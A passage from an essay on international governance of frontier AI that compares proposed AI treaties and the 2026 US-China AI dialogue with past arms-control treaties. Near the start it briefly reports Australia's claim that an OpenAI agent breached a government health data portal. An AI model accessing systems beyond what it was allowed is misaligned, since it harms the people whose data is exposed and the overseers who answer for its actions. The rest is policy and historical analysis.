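Other states would also find it hard to prove that the government was responsible. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but didn't hold it responsible for their abuses of civilians because there wasn't enough proof that it had effective control of those operations. Under the International Law Commission's rules, owning a company doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. A government could own an AI laboratory, benefit from its work and deny having ordered anything illegal.

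In 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed on television to having passed on nuclear technology. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's president pardoned him the day after the confession. The government denied involvement and didn't let foreign investigators question him. Other governments had good evidence of what Khan had sold but much less about who had approved it.

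Treaty drafters can avoid part of this problem by making each state responsible for preventing violations on its territory, as MIRI's draft does. Other states would then have to prove only that the training run took place. The responsible state might still hide the evidence, so inspectors would have to answer to an outside body as well as the company's own government. Evaluators chosen by the US government, for example, would do little to reassure the Chinese government about OpenAI, even if they reassured Congress.

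Foreign governments can also act against the company directly. The United States restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The sanctions hurt the company badly but did not stop it, partly because China's government had a strong interest in its recovery.

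A government may not know what its companies have done. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first talks took place shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

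After that visit, both governments published summaries of their agreement. The American summary described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel as part of an eight-point consensus.

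Neither summary contained a limit on development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. A president who believes that expects to do well in the race, so he has less to gain from mutual restraint.

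On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" without describing them.

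| Subject | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written summaries, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written summaries, September |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's words in the Chinese account of the November meeting |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, November |

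The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), presents human control as something Xi called for, not as a rule both leaders accepted.

US and Chinese leaders have put related promises in writing before. In November 2024, the White House said Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risk, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Shenzhen* (2026).

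A spoken understanding gives the other side very little to enforce, though it can still influence what armies do, and a leader may find it easier to accept than a text that opponents can criticize in detail. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. The amount of participation matters because even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is formally involved in the decision.

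The incident channel is more practical. It could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and MIRI's phased plan for a treaty also includes secure channels at an early stage. But the channel wouldn't detect cheating, because each government would report only what it chose to. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

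Even the channel for passing on incident reports depends on national law. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal requirement, and Trump has asked his AI task force whether to create one.

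## What past treaties achieved

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of them. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews that research. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The studies covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

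The studies measured things as different as child labor and trade flows. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, so a z far from zero is hard to explain by chance. The team then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

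The review also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties seemed to achieve less when more countries had negotiated them. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

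By that standard, MIRI's draft has better prospects than an agreement limited to reporting, because the draft provides for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves.

### How much the review can prove

Governments tend to write treaties about problems they have failed to solve alone, which can make a treaty look less effective than it is. A treaty can also look more effective than it is if only countries that already meant to comply have joined. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this second bias is real, but argues that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain the ones that join.

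Comparison groups are often weak too. Nearly every country joined the children's convention within about five years, so researchers had few non-members to compare with members. Standards for reporting abuses have also become stricter, so a country's record can look worse even if its conduct hasn't changed.

Another problem with the Z-statistic is that it measures how clear an effect is, not how large. Suppose one treaty cut a pollutant by an estimated 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.25, and another cut it by an estimated 40 percent, with a standard error of 30. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second about 1.3, so the second treaty ranks lower even though it may have cut the pollutant 40 times as much.

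The finding on enforcement could also partly reflect selection, if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep. The review excluded agreements between two countries, which leaves out most of the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their nuclear forces. It gives good reason to distrust a treaty without penalties, but it provides little evidence about whether two rivals can restrain a dangerous technology, and individual cases are more useful for that question.

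### Five treaties and how they fared

| Treaty | What it limited | How members checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size of warships, and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections | Expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in countries that did not yet have them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | In force, but North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
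| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspections | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | Ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspections by a dedicated agency | In force; members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |

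### Battleships

The Washington treaty set the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and capped new battleships at 35,000 tons. The navies scrapped or canceled dozens of ships, and the United States did not start another battleship until 1937.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but it capped only the size of each cruiser, at 10,000 tons, and not the number, so navies competed to build cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited how many cruisers the United States, Britain and Japan could have, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. A cap on training compute could similarly shift effort toward running finished models for longer.

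Without inspectors, each navy relied on attachés and spies to check on the others. A navy could not hide a battleship for the years it took to build, but it could more easily misstate the ship's weight. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the weight limit by a tenth or more.

Private shipyards built many of the warships, but they had few customers other than governments, which could restrain them by not placing orders. The treaty also barred members from letting their yards build oversized warships for other countries. Firms could still oppose limits politically. In 1929 the lobbyist William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders for fees he said they owed him, partly for opposing cruiser limits at a 1927 conference in Geneva.

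Japan eventually demanded equality with Britain and the United States. It gave formal notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934, and because the treaty required two years' notice, the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Some accounts date Japan's exit to January 1936, when its delegates walked out of a later naval conference in London. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size.

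### Nuclear weapons

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason the number is lower than he feared, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 the government announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the required three months' notice ended. In a separate deal in 1994, it froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.

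That deal collapsed, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its exit again. It claimed it owed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993. Finke notes that the UN does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still carried out a nuclear test in October 2006.

Inspection worked well in this case, but the response failed. The IAEA can only report a violation to its members and the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Even when the council imposes sanctions, it depends on each state to carry them out.

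The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has always depended on other agreements and laws. The IAEA, which was founded under a separate treaty, carries out inspections under agreements with individual countries. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to build a bomb. Private companies supply reactors and uranium, so governments also needed licensing and export laws. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network exploited gaps in those laws, and in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to outlaw private trafficking of this kind.

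### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders expanded their program, hiding much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratory. They learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

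Tens of thousands of people had worked on the program. If each of 30,000 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure would have been about 95 percent every year, so each person's real chance must have been far lower. An AI treaty that relied on whistleblowers would face the same difficulty in any country that can watch its scientists closely and punish their families.

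The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to enforce the ban at home, but the United States did not make violating it a federal crime until 1990, 15 years after the convention took effect. In 2001, the US rejected a proposal to add inspections, partly because it feared they would expose companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did much more to check compliance. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch members destroy their weapons and visit commercial chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

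Any member can also demand an inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared accusations in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. The convention got rid of declared stockpiles, but it could not stop a government that was willing to lie and was protected by Russia's veto in the Security Council.

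Ordinary factories handle chemicals that can become weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention had to regulate private firms through national laws. Congress passed the US law in 1998. The chemical industry had supported ratification, partly because countries outside the convention would lose some of their chemical trade. Inspectors protected trade secrets by setting their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical was present. AI inspectors would need a similar safeguard, such as a test that detects a forbidden training run without exposing the model.

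### Missile defense

The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defense sites each, which they cut to one each in 1974. If neither country could block a nuclear attack, they would not need to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defenses. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters had different aims, and advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time.

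Each side used satellites to watch the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied a violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. This is the best example among the five of a great power reversing a breach, though it happened when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations for other reasons.

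The two countries signed a companion agreement on the same day to limit offensive missiles, since limiting defenses made little sense without it. Contractors built missile defenses only for their own governments, so neither country needed a separate law to restrain its contractors.

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that the country needed protection from states such as North Korea. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

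### Do great powers give up only what they can replace?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If they are right, a treaty limiting frontier AI would have to do something new.

The ban on biological weapons fits the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues well. Such weapons could infect the attacker's own side, and the countries that gave them up often had better weapons. British analysts at the time expected biological weapons to add a "negligible additional deterrent effect" to that of nuclear bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the ABM Treaty lasted only as long as missile defense looked ineffective. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required most members to give up nuclear weapons but let five powers keep theirs,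 and many of the others could rely on an ally's protection.

Conventional bombs can replace chemical weapons for most purposes, but gas also forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the American security think tank CNAS, uses this example to argue that states sometimes give up a weapon with real military value because they find it horrible and fear retaliation in kind. But states don't always give up a weapon even when they have a substitute. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still secretly built an arsenal of biological weapons.

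The Washington Naval Treaty is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that states only limit weapons they can do without. Most admirals in 1922 considered the battleship the decisive weapon at sea, and aircraft carriers were unproven. Yet the leading naval powers stopped building larger battleships for almost 15 years. Cruisers and carriers could be considered partial substitutes, but almost any weapon has a partial substitute. If those count, no treaty could disprove the claim.

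Limits on nuclear warheads raise a similar doubt. Nuclear warheads have no substitute, but Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts in the number they deployed. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could survive an attack and retaliate, an extra warhead added little.

Great powers have rarely abandoned a weapon they could not replace, but they have accepted ceilings on such weapons when each kept a large force and additional weapons would have brought little advantage. A cap that let AI companies keep their existing models would resemble those ceilings.

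Whether governments would accept limits on frontier AI depends on what they expect from the next model. A government that expects it to be slightly better than the last would be giving up something like one more warhead. One that thinks it could lead to an obedient superintelligence would be giving up something like the first atomic bomb, and no great power has agreed to forgo an advantage like that. Leaders who believed that nobody could control a superintelligence might see it as closer to a germ weapon that infects their own troops.

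Major powers have accepted verified limits on their arms before. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that their list of arms treaties since the nineteenth century contains no precedent for this, but the same list includes inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and an "intrusive verification regime" under the chemical convention. START I even let each side keep inspectors at certain missile facilities around the clock, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that inspectors mostly counted finished weapons. Great powers have much less experience of letting rivals supervise research and development.

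A non-proliferation system for AI is probably the most feasible agreement between states, because it would preserve the leading states' advantage. For the same reason, it would do little to slow those states. Another option is an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. American officials proposed a similar monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The lack of precedent doesn't prove that a limit on AI is impossible, since no earlier technology was intelligent.

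### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical systems the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI. The nuclear comparison works best for chips, which inspectors can count. CNAS finds that arms control is easier when fewer states have to agree, which helps because only two countries lead AI development. Barnett warns that this advantage would shrink if development spread to more countries, and that a war between the United States and China could prevent any agreement.

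The chemical convention is a better model for the rules themselves, since it binds strong and weak countries alike and covers private industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that AI could even be easier to limit than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, and companies can't ignore the law as readily as governments can. They expect that advantage to fade as governments take more interest in the technology.

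The Chemical Weapons Convention required chemical companies to give up very little, because they had no public market for nerve gas and could keep selling ordinary chemicals. A treaty limiting frontier AI would require a company to give up its next product, so it would need to offer more in return, perhaps guaranteed access to chips for companies in member countries. Even that might not satisfy investors who had paid for a more capable model.

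A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. OPCW inspectors can confirm that a tank of nerve agent is gone by watching it burn, but nobody can confirm that a model is gone by watching one copy be deleted. The closest parallel is biological weapons, because a laboratory can regrow a stockpile from a small sample, and the Biological Weapons Convention was the worst of the treaties at detecting cheating.

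Inspecting software can also make it less useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyberweapon loses most of its value once a rival has seen it, whereas explosives are just as useful after inspectors count them. A government might therefore let foreign inspectors count its chips but not examine a model that had found flaws in a rival's networks.

Older treaties also had more time to work. A battleship took years to build, so when Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, other navies could prepare before it had a larger fleet. North Korea did not test a bomb until more than three years after it announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With AI, two years of better training methods might let developers do as much under an unchanged compute cap as they could previously have done with a hundred times more compute.

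The chemical convention's basic ban can cover new technology, though, because it forbids making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. No list of banned substances could keep up. In one experiment that Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, a small drug company's AI system proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within hours, many of them new. A rule like the convention's could ban AI built for attacks, but it would be of little use against superintelligence, whose developers could honestly say they were building it to cure disease.
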